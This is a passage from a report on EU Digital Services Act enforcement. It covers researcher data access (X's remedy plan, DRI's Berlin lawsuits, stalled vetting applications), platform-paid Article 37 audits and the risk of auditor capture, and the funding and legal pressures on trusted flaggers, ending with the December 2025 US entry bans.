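X had to propose remedies, and the Commission accepted its revised plan on 15 July 2026. X promised free access, faster decisions, "appropriate volumes" of data and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) calls the measures an important step, but the joint board of national regulators had judged the plan "overall inadequate". The Commission accepted it only after clarifying how X must carry it out. X has six months to implement the plan, under closer supervision than before, according to MLex's *X’s action plan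 to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026), so the deadline is in mid-January 2027.

An outside auditor will check the result. Bekavac and Palmieri want the auditor to compare the data X supplies with what users see, as the sockpuppet study did, because X could approve every applicant within days and still give them a poor dataset. This would be a much better test than confirming that X has an application form and a revised contract. Without it, X could decide for itself what the vague phrase "appropriate volumes" means.

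X has also challenged the Commission's decision in court, and the case was still pending in July. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which represents researchers, has asked to take part. If X wins, it could have much less reason to keep its promises.

The Commission does not appear to have made a final decision on researcher access at Meta or TikTok. In May 2026, its summary of enforcement on public data listed one decision against a company, the fine on X, and commitments it had accepted from AliExpress. TikTok settled a separate complaint about advertising, but the investigation into its treatment of researchers continued, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission took 17 months to get from its preliminary findings on X to a fine. At the same pace, it would decide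 on Meta and TikTok in about March 2027.

### Suing X in Berlin

Researchers studying an election can't wait 17 months, so Democracy Reporting International (DRI) went to court in Berlin with support from the civil rights group GFF.

X had refused to give DRI data on public posts around the German election of February 2025, such as their reach, likes and shares. DRI sued on 4 February, and less than 72 hours later the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide access, according to Euronews (2025). X contested the order, and the court lifted it on 13 May, so X never had to hand over the data.

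DRI lost because it had waited too long. German courts grant urgent orders only to people who act quickly, usually within a month or two of learning about the problem. But the judges found that DRI could rely on the DSA to demand data, as heise online's *Data access for researchers* reported. They also accepted that a German court could hear the claim, which GFF's *Strengthening Research Access to Platform Data Across the EU* (2025) presents as the main gain.

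DRI then asked X for data on the Hungarian election of April 2026, to look for coordinated fake accounts and foreign interference. This time it set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. A different judge at the same court dismissed the claim, deciding that German courts had no jurisdiction after all. DRI appealed to Berlin's higher regional court, the Kammergericht, and won on 17 February 2026. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), written by DRI and GFF staff, explains the court's reasoning.

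Under EU rules, people normally have to sue a company where it is based, which for X means Ireland. Litigation there is expensive, and few research projects have a budget for it. An exception allows people to sue elsewhere over certain civil wrongs. The Kammergericht treated the refusal of data as such a wrong, so DRI could sue in Germany.

X also argued that only individuals could count as researchers, that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims, and that DRI's data protection measures were inadequate. The court found nothing in the DSA that limits the term "researcher" to individuals, and it didn't accept that political aims would disqualify DRI. X had not explained why the data protection measures were inadequate. The court ordered X to give DRI access through its programming interface until 30 June, without limits on the amount of data.

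*Data access under the DSA*, by Hausfeld, the law firm that represented DRI, describes the judgment as final. Researchers based in Germany therefore have a strong precedent for suing a platform directly over public data, though other German courts may disagree. Peers noted in October 2026 that it was not yet clear from the case law whether individuals can enforce the DSA against companies in court, alongside the Commission's own enforcement.

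Urgent proceedings also suit some kinds of research better than others. An election has a fixed date, so a judge can see why data that arrives after the vote would be useless. A team studying how recommendations affect teenagers' sleep would struggle to show that it needs the data urgently, and would probably have to file an ordinary lawsuit.

The Berlin ruling doesn't help researchers who want non-public data, because a coordinator decides on their applications. For most large platforms, a researcher challenging a refusal would face an Irish authority under Irish law.

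### Applications for non-public data

Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator, expected a high volume of applications for data from platforms based in Ireland. By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the application portal opened, coordinators across the EU had received only 49 applications.

The Commission gave this figure after it and several coordinators held a roundtable with the platforms that day. Most applicants wanted data from social media companies, and their research topics included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The platforms described their preparations, such as data catalogues, and said they were willing to cooperate. Four months later, Weller still found the catalogues superficial.

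A Commission official said in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that no researcher had obtained access yet, but that national regulators were getting closer to granting it after a difficult start. In *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a briefing from around June, the Irish law firm Matheson expected that it would "not be long" before Coimisiún na Meán sent its first reasoned request. There had still been no approvals by the time of Weller's talk in September.

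No approval had been granted by mid-September, so by then no platform could have received a reasoned request and no researcher could have received data through this route. No approval appears to have been made public between then and early December.

The number of refusals is less clear. In May, the Commission described all 49 applications as under assessment, although Coimisiún na Meán had refused at least one in February. The 80-working-day limit would have passed by about 10 September even for an application filed on 19 May, so by then coordinators must have refused or delayed every application that researchers had not withdrawn.

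*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) is a candid account of a refused request for data. The team, two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and livestreams had promoted candidates on TikTok before Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that they couldn't get reliably through TikTok's research interface, and for non-public data, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for moderators.

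They applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions:

- The team had not proved that its members worked for a research organisation.
- It had not said enough about its independence from commercial interests.
- Its evidence on data security and confidentiality was insufficient.
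- It had not justified the data and time periods it requested.
- It had not explained clearly which results it would publish, given the need to protect personal data.

The first failure is the most surprising, since all three researchers worked full-time at universities. They had submitted documents in a language that Coimisiún na Meán does not accept, which the regulator could have solved with one email asking for a translation. The other failures were harder to fix. The team had written the kind of data management plan that funders usually accept, but Coimisiún na Meán wanted as much detail as a legal filing would contain.

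Goanta and Iamnitchi largely accept the criticism. They applied partly to test the procedure, before coordinators had published most of their guidance. They advise treating an application as the university's responsibility and involving its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Two of the team had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure, so a less experienced group would probably have done no better.

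Coordinators now discuss applications with researchers over several rounds before considering approval, according to Weller. This should prevent refusals over a missing translation, but it may also explain part of the delay.

### What the platforms object to

Privacy is the platforms' main argument. After the preliminary findings of October 2025, TikTok said that loosening its safeguards for researchers could put the DSA in conflict with the GDPR, and asked regulators to explain how to satisfy both, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. While the detailed rules were being drafted, platforms also warned that researchers might handle sensitive data carelessly. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's personality quiz.

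Data sensitivity is a weak reason to deny researchers access to public posts. X offered equivalent access to anyone who paid at least $5,000 a month, so it could hardly claim the same data were too sensitive for a university. The concern is much more serious for non-public data. A record of every video a teenager watched could reveal an eating disorder or sexual orientation, and removing the teenager's name may not be enough to hide their identity, so strict vetting makes sense for such data.

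TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything no longer available through its interface, and Meta sends researchers lists of posts they must delete. Users who take down their own posts have a reasonable interest in having them removed from research files too. But these rules also make researchers delete posts that the platform removed for hate speech or manipulation, which are among the most useful for studying systemic risks. The companies could let researchers keep those posts in a secure environment, while still requiring them to delete posts that users took down.

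Platforms also dislike broad requests for raw data. In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), Pierri, Araujo and colleagues report meeting several companies during an 18-month pilot supported by the European Research Council. Some company representatives suggested that researchers submit hypotheses for the platform to test. This would protect users' data and spare the company from preparing large datasets for people who don't yet know what they need. But researchers would have to trust the company's data and analysis, even when the results could embarrass the company.

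The complaint about vague requests has some merit. Finding and documenting data from an internal system takes engineers' time, and Goanta and Iamnitchi concede that poorly prepared applications also lengthen an already long queue at the regulator. But this doesn't explain the refusal of simple, precise requests, such as one for a list of the 1,000 most-viewed posts.

### What published research has used instead

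No applications have been approved, so no published study can rest on non-public data from the vetting procedure. Some studies use public data from the official interfaces, but several of these examine the interfaces themselves and report missing posts or inaccurate view counts. Bekavac and Mayer needed access to both companies' interfaces for their comparison, and they could measure the gaps only because they had also collected the posts independently.

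Researchers have other ways to get data, and each has its own weakness.

| Method | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official research interface | Large numbers of public posts | Removed posts, short-lived formats and internal labels are missing |
| Scraping with sockpuppet accounts | An exact record of what the platform recommended | An artificial account may not behave like a real person |
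| Data donation, in which users hand over copies of their own data | The experience of real people | Volunteers may be untypical, and posts may vanish before anyone collects them |
| Collaboration with the platform | Internal data and experiments on real users | The company controls the conditions of the study |

Academics have had the deepest access when collaborating with platforms. Meta let about two dozen prominent researchers study Facebook and Instagram from the inside to learn about their effects around the 2020 US election. According to Pierri and colleagues, temporary changes that Meta made to its algorithms because of the election affected some of the results, and the published research did not disclose the changes. Other researchers later found that the work made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were.

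The project's official independent observer described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and concluded that researchers needed a law such as the DSA. Vetted researchers could in principle ask Meta for a record of changes to its ranking system during the study period, but they would have to know that such a record might matter.

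## Yearly audits paid for by the platforms

Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large platform to choose and pay an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor has a legal right to inspect the platform and judges whether it has met its duties under the DSA and kept the promises it made in voluntary codes of conduct. Meta also chose the researchers who studied its platforms around the 2020 election, and it set the conditions of their work.

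### Independence and access

The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. The same organisation cannot audit the platform for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

The platform itself checks whether a firm meets these conditions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which the European Commission adopted in October 2023 to detail the audit rules, lists consultancy, training, software development and outsourced content moderation among the services that can disqualify a firm. Financial auditing does not disqualify a firm, so a DSA auditor may also hold a larger contract to audit the same company's accounts.

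X's first auditor was FTI Consulting, an American consultancy. In its *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), the firm says it checked for conflicts of interest and used only staff who had not worked on any X matter for at least 12 months. The 12-month assurance covers the team, but the rule applies to the whole firm. FTI also declined to attach proof of its expertise, but offered to share it confidentially on request.

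Before the audit starts, the platform must describe its internal controls, its algorithms and the benchmarks it uses to measure its compliance. The auditor can then demand any data it needs, including personal data, and access to staff, premises, computer systems and test environments. The auditor can ask for more at any point, whereas a vetted researcher must specify the data in advance. The platform may not influence the auditor's methods or conclusions.

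### How an auditor reaches a grade

The auditor judges each duty separately and must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which the European Commission defines as high but not absolute. FTI began work six weeks after that definition was published, but it used its own, a level of comfort "considered adequate given the likely benefits achieved", and wrote that it had no other pertinent definition.

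To check whether a platform gives trusted flaggers' notices priority, an auditor first estimates how likely such a service is to break this duty, how likely the platform's own checks are to miss the problem, and how likely the auditor is to miss it too. The higher these risks, the more evidence it needs. The auditor then examines the platform's controls, such as a separate queue, and analyses its records, perhaps by comparing how long flaggers' notices and other notices take to process. The auditor has to test the service directly, for instance by sending trial notices, only if it has reasonable doubts or thinks a test necessary.

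An audit's result depends heavily on what counts as prompt, and auditors base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that Facebook had defined "without undue delay" as 72 hours for users' complaints but had no definition for trusted flaggers' notices. By the 72-hour standard, Meta's average of 75.4 hours for Debunk.org's reports would have been slightly too slow. The accounting firm EY, which audits Facebook, had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation, so it did not supply a definition either.

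Holznagel objects that such an audit measures compliance with the platform's reading of the law instead of the law itself. The objection is strongest where a duty is vague, because a platform can hardly fail to meet a benchmark it hasn't set.

Auditors grade compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative. Comments may suggest improvements but should not cast doubt on compliance. A single negative grade makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach the required level of assurance must explain why.

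If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has one month from receiving the recommendations to adopt an *audit implementation report* setting out its response. It may reject a recommendation, but it must justify the refusal and describe any alternative measures.

### Three rounds of reports

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, carried out 17 of them (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, a small firm, audited Wikipedia (Tech Policy Press, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*). Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes* puts the total length of the audit reports at almost 3,000 pages.

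KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Services with a published audit** | 19 | 23 |
| **Negative overall opinions** | 84% | 83% |
| **Duties graded positive** | 72% | 79% |
| **Duties graded positive with comments** | 17% | 15% |
| **Duties graded negative** | 11% | 6% |

KPMG is a DSA auditor, so it has an interest in showing that the system works. Its 84% corresponds to 16 services, while Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports in the same round. The counts may differ because of how each source treated reports without an overall opinion.

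The three percentages for duties add up to 100, so they leave out duties that the auditors did not grade. In 2025, ungraded duties made up between 17% and 20% of the total for Zalando, Facebook and Instagram. Zalando's auditors said they lacked evidence. Auditors left duties ungraded at Facebook and Instagram mainly because the Commission was already investigating.

The third round was still coming out in early December 2026, and no complete count of its grades appears to exist. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to introduce site-wide age checks, and FTI rejected its argument that they would push people towards less safe alternatives and endanger adults' privacy.

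OpenAI's first audit report on ChatGPT could be completed as late as around the start of 2028. A newly designated service's first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies it, and the auditor then has a year to finish.

### What auditors found on flaggers and researchers

No platform received a negative grade in 2024 for its handling of trusted flaggers' notices. In 2025, according to KPMG, 23% did. Auditors found that platforms had not given the notices priority and had unduly delayed decisions on them. Some had no procedure for these notices, and some lacked the technology to identify or verify a trusted flagger.

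These findings support the flaggers' complaints about forms that treat them like any other user. Coordinators approved the first trusted flaggers only in March 2024, so the first auditors had few notices to examine, and the sudden rise probably does not mean that platforms got worse.

Auditors also noticed that some platforms' decisions had never reached the Commission's public database, which seems to be missing more than half of the actions prompted by trusted flaggers. But *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the 19 first-round audits and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency data.

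On researcher access, auditors gave one negative grade in the first round and none in the second, but they did not grade many of the services most likely to receive a negative one. For the duty to share publicly accessible data, they reached no conclusion on 24% of services in 2025 because of Commission investigations. The Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok that October and fined X in December, partly for failures on researcher access.

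The grades for access to non-public data are even less informative. Researchers could not apply until 29 October 2025, after the audit period, and about half the services marked these duties as not applicable. Auditors graded the rest before any researcher had made a request, so a positive grade could show only that a platform had written policies and assigned staff. The rules have applied for most of the third audit period, but coordinators had approved no requests by mid-September 2026, so auditors still had no completed request to examine.

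### What auditors declined to judge

In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. The lists included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are among the DSA's most important.

The auditors were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry association whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group advises auditors in many cases not to judge whether a platform has met a duty that the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

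The official reason for skipping duties under investigation is weak. An auditor who waited for evidence that somebody else might hold could never reach a conclusion, and EY stated that Meta had cooperated fully with its requests. Under the delegated act, outside warning signs are grounds for doubt and doubt is a reason to test, so an investigation should lead an auditor to examine a duty more closely. Holznagel finds no provision in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip a duty for this reason, and Albert notes that by December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed the practice.

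Algorithms are the other large gap in the audits. EY stated in its YouTube audit that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn included similar statements. EY did inspect YouTube's code and confirmed that the recommender system used the main parameters YouTube had disclosed. But this provides little evidence of whether the system harms anyone, which is the question behind the duty to assess systemic risks.

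### How X answered its auditor

FTI disregarded the industry guidance and graded X on duties that the Commission was investigating. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative grades on systemic risk. Among other failures, X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems and advertising affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but did not provide it.

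X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) describes changes the company was willing to make. X repaired a faulty contact page that had made it hard for authorities to find the right form. It also agreed to publish the grounds for users' complaints in its next transparency report, after FTI gave it a negative grade for omitting them.

X refused a more sensitive recommendation, to use a consistent process for all accounts. FTI had found "insufficient evidence of objectivity" in how X enforced its rules, because accounts with many followers or certain checkmarks could receive special treatment. X replied that it had to consider context, that posts from large accounts spread further and need moderating first, and that paying users were subject to the same rules.

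X's argument is a good reason to look at large accounts sooner, but not to hold them to a different standard. FTI was the strictest auditor of the first round, but its grade here was puzzlingly generous. It marked this duty "positive with comments", although it questioned whether X enforced its rules objectively, which is what the duty requires.

X also refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and the unclear law. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025) confirms that the company then hired BDO, another large accounting firm. BDO withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. It gave no negative grades on the duties it did assess, but its overall opinion was still negative because of the number of investigations.

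### Whether paying clients get lenient auditors

The legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned before the EU passed the DSA that platforms could capture their auditors. Only a few very large platforms need auditing, and few firms are big enough to audit them. A firm that loses one of these clients cannot easily replace it, and the client knows this.

Auditors have not approved everything, even though the platforms pay them. In 2025 they gave negative overall opinions to 19 of 23 services, almost all of them paying clients. But a single failed duty is enough for a negative opinion, and FTI's audit listed 78 legal duties for X. A service graded on that many duties would fail four or five of them at the 2025 average failure rate of 6%.

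In 2025, audit results varied widely by duty. 43% of services received a negative grade on telling people what happened to their reports and how to challenge the decision. On the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, 5% to 9% received a negative grade, and auditors reached no conclusion for another 17% or 18%. Auditors gave no negative grades on recommender systems.

Auditors may find it easier to prove that an email is missing than that a risk assessment is poor. Vague law and fear of liability could produce this pattern even if auditors have no wish to please the client. FTI's first audit of X suggests that a firm can still reach conclusions on the harder duties, although X may also have been less compliant than other platforms.

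X's change of auditor is the best evidence of capture, since the negative grades on systemic risk disappeared without X adopting the recommendations. But this is only one case, and some EU audit rules require clients to change auditors periodically. AliExpress was the only other service from the first round to switch. Pornhub kept FTI after a negative grade, and Wikipedia kept its auditor while going from no negative grades to the highest share of them among all services. Wikipedia's share may be inflated, because its auditor graded whole articles of the law and KPMG counted each grade once for every duty in the article.

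Relying on an audit doesn't necessarily protect a platform from a fine. X cited the conclusions of an independent audit to defend its advertising archive, and the European Commission (2026) addressed that argument in its decision to fine the company.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that only paid professionals could inspect so many internal systems every year. FTI had ten people on the X audit, which lasted from March to August 2024. A charity or university could not do that much work for more than two dozen services, and few platforms would want to give a changing group of volunteers access to their code and personal data.

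This is a good argument for paying professionals, but not for letting the platform choose them. The Commission could assign auditors and charge the platforms, and the auditors would keep the same depth of access. That would require a change in the law and more qualified firms. A smaller reform would require a platform that replaces an auditor after a negative grade to explain why, and require the new auditor to say whether the platform had fixed each problem.

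### The auditor's position beside the other two roles

| | Trusted flagger | Vetted researcher | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses them** | The coordinator in their own country | The coordinator in the platform's home country | The platform |
| **Who pays** | The organisation | The researcher's funders | The platform |
| **What they can see** | Public content and the platform's replies to their notices | The non-public data specified for one project | All data, systems, staff and premises needed for the audit |
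| **What they may publish** | Their own findings, and a compulsory annual report without personal data | Their results, free of charge, but not the underlying data | A report that the platform publishes |

Auditors have by far the deepest access, but they depend most on the company they examine. A platform can replace an auditor who reaches an unwelcome conclusion, but it cannot replace a trusted flagger or a vetted researcher for doing so.

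The platform must publish the audit within three months of its completion, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It may remove confidential information and details that would endanger security, but the Commission and the home coordinator receive the full version. A researcher who wants to know what a platform removed would have to request the underlying data under Article 40.

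## Money, staff and legal risk for flaggers and researchers

Platforms pay their auditors, but the DSA sets aside no money for trusted flaggers or vetted researchers, who have to find their own funding. One flagger told Sekwenz and colleagues that the work was "basically just an extra task" on top of an existing job, with no specific budget.

### The work behind a notice

At one consumer organisation, whichever employees had time did the flagging. Several flaggers had built or bought software that scans platforms and lists suspicious items, but people still had to review the results.

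Another interviewee said the work around each notice includes training staff, storing evidence, checking whether the item has been removed and preparing figures for the annual report. Sometimes the flagger has to start over because platforms restore what they removed. They had taken down some large pages three times after this flagger's reports and were restoring them again.

Reports at e-Enfance take an average of 60 to 75 minutes each. At that rate, its 1,946 requests as a trusted flagger in 2025 would have taken roughly 1,950 to 2,430 hours, or 1.2 to 1.5 full-time jobs at 1,600 hours a year. If the same average holds for all 4,150 of its removal requests, including those about private messages, the total is about 2.6 to 3.2 jobs.

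The average covers the helpline's work in general and may include time spent talking to victims, so flagging alone could take less time. But it probably leaves out training and the annual report.

An association that runs a national helpline seven days a week can afford one or two salaries, but a charity with four employees would have to give up a large part of its other work. One interviewee knew of organisations that had not applied for trusted flagger status because it was unpaid. Regulators and campaigners met the same attitude early on. A participant asked "Why would an NGO work for free?" in the autumn 2024 focus groups for Democracy Reporting International's *From Policy to Practice*.

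Sekwenz and colleagues worry that communities without a well-resourced organisation get no trusted flagger, while the public may assume that the DSA has already addressed their problems.

Lenoir (2024), in *The Difficult Life of Trusted Flaggers*, expected businesses to have an easier time because protecting intellectual property pays for itself, and feared that their notices would take up most of the platforms' attention. The Commission's list of trusted flaggers only partly supports his prediction, since flaggers covering intellectual property are no more common on it than those covering illegal speech or cyber violence. But the list doesn't show how many notices each organisation sends, and a commercial firm with automated searches can send far more than a charity.

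### How the DSA pays for other kinds of oversight

Platforms already finance oversight under three other parts of the DSA, and the arrangements differ a great deal in how well they protect independence.

| | Supervisory fee (Article 43) | Dispute-settlement bodies (Article 21) | Yearly audits (Article 37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Very large platforms | Mainly platforms, case by case | The audited platform |
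| **Who receives the money** | The Commission | A body certified by a national coordinator | An accounting firm or consultancy |
| **Who chooses the recipient** | The law | The user who brings the dispute | The platform |
| **Likely pressure on the recipient** | Little, because payment is compulsory | To attract users | To keep the client |

A company that dislikes an investigation can challenge its supervisory fee in court, but it cannot stop paying or switch to a more lenient regulator. Meta and TikTok both sued, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on their fees because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place while the Commission corrected the mistake.

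The fee's ceiling depends on a company's net income, which is a flaw because a platform whose owner makes no profit pays nothing, however much supervision it needs.

Dispute-settlement bodies are private organisations that review platforms' decisions outside court. Users pay them little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user doesn't have to cover its costs unless the user acted in bad faith. The body must be financially independent of platforms, and its members' pay must not depend on the outcome.

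Dispute settlement bodies may favour users, because users choose which body hears their case and one that often sided with platforms would soon run out of cases. HateAid won most of the disputes that these bodies decided in its test, which could mean either that its cases were strong or that the bodies were sympathetic. Such a bias does limited damage because platforms can ignore the decisions. A trusted flagger can use the same bodies and recover the cost of a successful dispute, but it is not compensated for the hours it spent on the original notice.

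Audits offer the weakest protection against dependence on platforms, because a platform can replace its auditor. Platforms also pay the supervisory fee, but this doesn't make the supervisor dependent on them, so who allocates the money matters more than who provides it.

### Proposals for paying flaggers and researchers

The French hotline Point de Contact wants a dedicated fund for trusted flaggers, according to INHOPE. e-Enfance proposes a more detailed version, in which very large platforms would pay contributions modelled on the supervisory fee. The money would go to flaggers that protect fundamental rights. Each flagger's share would depend on the number and quality of its priority notices, its staff, its technology spending and its range of expertise.

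Such a fund need not be large. Funding two jobs at each of the 90 flaggers on the November list, at €70,000 per job, would cost €12.6 million a year, or €450,000 for each of the 28 very large platforms if they shared it equally. The real figure would probably be lower, because many flaggers are companies or public bodies that need no subsidy.

Dividing the money is harder. A flagger paid more for sending more notices would have a reason to send doubtful ones, or to report 20 pages separately instead of together. e-Enfance sends many notices, so it would also do well under its own formula. A fixed grant for several years would be safer, with renewal depending on an independent check of a random sample of notices.

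Somebody other than the coordinator should award the grants. A coordinator that controlled both a flagger's status and its income would have a lot of power over it, and groups that already suspect governments of using flaggers to suppress speech would have more reason to say so.

State grants carry the same risk. Lenoir thinks public money may be necessary at first, but points out that an association that gets 80% of its income from one government agency will struggle to look neutral. He wants flaggers to find a mix of funders over time. This is easier in countries with rich foundations, so relying on mixed funding would probably widen the gap between countries with many trusted flaggers and those with few.

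A grant for a defined study is less awkward than one that pays for flagging, because the researcher publishes the results for anyone to examine. Democracy Reporting International reported in 2024 that Germany planned research grants of up to €300,000. Regulators in its focus groups particularly valued evidence on systemic risks from civil society organisations, but those organisations said they lacked the money to collect it.

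Some flaggers cover their costs with membership fees. This suits an association of film studios, whose members benefit directly from removals, but it would not work for an organisation that flags on behalf of harassed teenagers. Members may also expect a say in what the organisation flags, so coordinators should look at membership income as closely as other funding.

Flaggers differ on taking money from platforms. One interviewee said that applicants had to show they received none, or only negligible amounts. But Sekwenz and colleagues checked the websites of the organisations they had interviewed and found declared income from governments, donations, corporate members and the platforms themselves. The Commission's draft guidelines would allow platform money. A compulsory fund would be better, because the flagger would owe nothing to any particular company.

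Vetted researchers depend on universities and research funders, and their main financial problem may be timing. Grants and contracts end on fixed dates, but researchers cannot reliably predict how long an application for non-public data will take. Coordinators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026, so a researcher who started a one-year contract when the portal opened in October 2025 would probably have left before any data arrived.

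Funders could reduce this risk by awarding a small grant for the application and releasing the rest when access begins. The application needs its own budget because it requires lawyers, data protection staff and security specialists as well as researchers. Large universities already employ such people, but a small civil society organisation would have to pay for them before knowing whether it would receive the data.

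### Too few people at the regulators

The coordinators who vet flaggers and researchers are also short of money and staff. Germany's coordinator needs about 91 full-time posts, according to an estimate in the law that created it. By the end of 2025 it had 34, of which 30 were filled, according to PPC Land's *Germany's DSA enforcer*. Ten of the 34 had no confirmed funding for that year. The filled posts were 33% of the estimated need. PPC Land's figure of 37% includes the empty posts.

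Complaints that year came to nearly 70 for each of these 30 people. Most were about poorly explained decisions or hard-to-use reporting systems, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the agency that houses the coordinator. Both are also common complaints among trusted flaggers.

Germany is still better off than many countries. Democracy Reporting International's focus groups included eight officials from six small and medium-sized member states. Their DSA teams typically had five to ten people, and only one had more than 20. Four of the six countries had not yet passed the national law their coordinator needed to take formal decisions. Some officials described budget cuts, and most offices had to manage with existing employees. These figures are two years old, so some teams have probably grown.

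More recent evidence is limited. *DSA implementation in practice* (2026), by MedDMO, a Mediterranean network of researchers and fact-checkers, draws on a survey of 14 of the EU's 27 coordinators, conducted between 3 June and 15 July 2026. MedDMO calls the survey exploratory.

Small teams make coordinators more likely to err both in approving flaggers and in monitoring them afterwards. Democracy Reporting International heard that coordinators had repeatedly rejected some established organisations, under procedures too unclear to challenge. After approval, the same few officials must notice if a flagger's work deteriorates. Many coordinators began as telecoms regulators with little experience of illegal content, so they also rely on the expertise of the organisations they are supposed to check.

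For researchers, the bottleneck is Ireland, where the coordinator needs lawyers and engineers available immediately to judge a platform's objections within 15 days. The Irish government had given the coordinator €6 million by 2024, more than most coordinators could expect, but the supervisory fee goes only to the Commission. Sharing some of the fee with coordinators that handle researchers' requests would help pay for that work.

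### Lawsuits and public attacks

Flaggers who help to enforce the DSA can face a platform's lawyers in court. One interviewee described supplying evidence of infringements for court cases in which platforms "need to discredit our evidence", and said the organisation was making itself vulnerable while "working for free". The interviewee did not name a case, so the account is hard to check, but a company facing a large fine has an obvious reason to attack the evidence. Another flagger protects itself by having two people assess every item, which makes notices more reliable but more expensive.

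Researchers and campaign groups face lawsuits over what they publish. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in California in July 2023, partly over how the group had collected data for its reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, and X appealed. Lenoir observed that such cases consume time and resources, whatever their merits. A company with a large legal department can bear the cost of losing, while its opponent may have to stop other work to defend itself.

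An eligible researcher sued in a European court for scraping public data could rely on the Commission's DSA decision against X, but a judge in California would not have to follow it. A 2024 EU directive lets courts dismiss abusive cross-border lawsuits early when they target people who speak out on public matters. It also lets courts refuse to enforce judgments from similar lawsuits outside the EU, but neither the directive nor the DSA pays for a lawyer.

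A badly worded announcement can set off public attacks. When Germany's coordinator announced the country's first trusted flagger, REspect!, in October 2024, its press release suggested that platforms could now remove "hate and fake news" more easily, although much hateful or false speech is legal. Critics said the scheme enabled state censorship, and the coordinator had to explain that it had meant only illegal content. REspect! was linked to the dispute from the first day, though it had done nothing to cause it.

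Opponents can also use the annual reports that flaggers must publish. Lenoir notes that they can accuse a flagger of reporting too much if platforms remove half of what it reports, and of having too much influence if platforms remove 95%. A removal rate alone doesn't justify either accusation, but flaggers still have to publish the figures because the public has no other way to check a privileged organisation.

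### The US entry bans

On 23 December 2025, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country. Two of them, Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, run HateAid, one of Germany's trusted flaggers. The others were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton.

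Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused "ideologues in Europe" of coercing American platforms to punish opinions they opposed (Hussein, 2025, *U.S. bars five Europeans it says pressured tech firms to censor American*). He called this "extraterritorial censorship". DW reported that the State Department specifically mentioned HateAid's role as a trusted flagger. The department barred the five Europeans under a provision of immigration law that excludes people whose presence could have serious adverse consequences for foreign policy. The administration had announced in May that it would apply this provision to foreigners who demanded, for example, that American companies adopt "global content moderation policies" (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *DOS announces new visa restriction policy for foreign nationals who censor Americans*).

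The Commission strongly condemned the bans the next day. It defended the EU's "sovereign right to regulate economic activity" and said its digital rules treat all companies without discrimination (European Commission, 2025). It asked the US for clarification and promised to respond "swiftly and decisively" if necessary. HateAid's directors called the ban an act of repression. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the DSA had "absolutely no extraterritorial reach".

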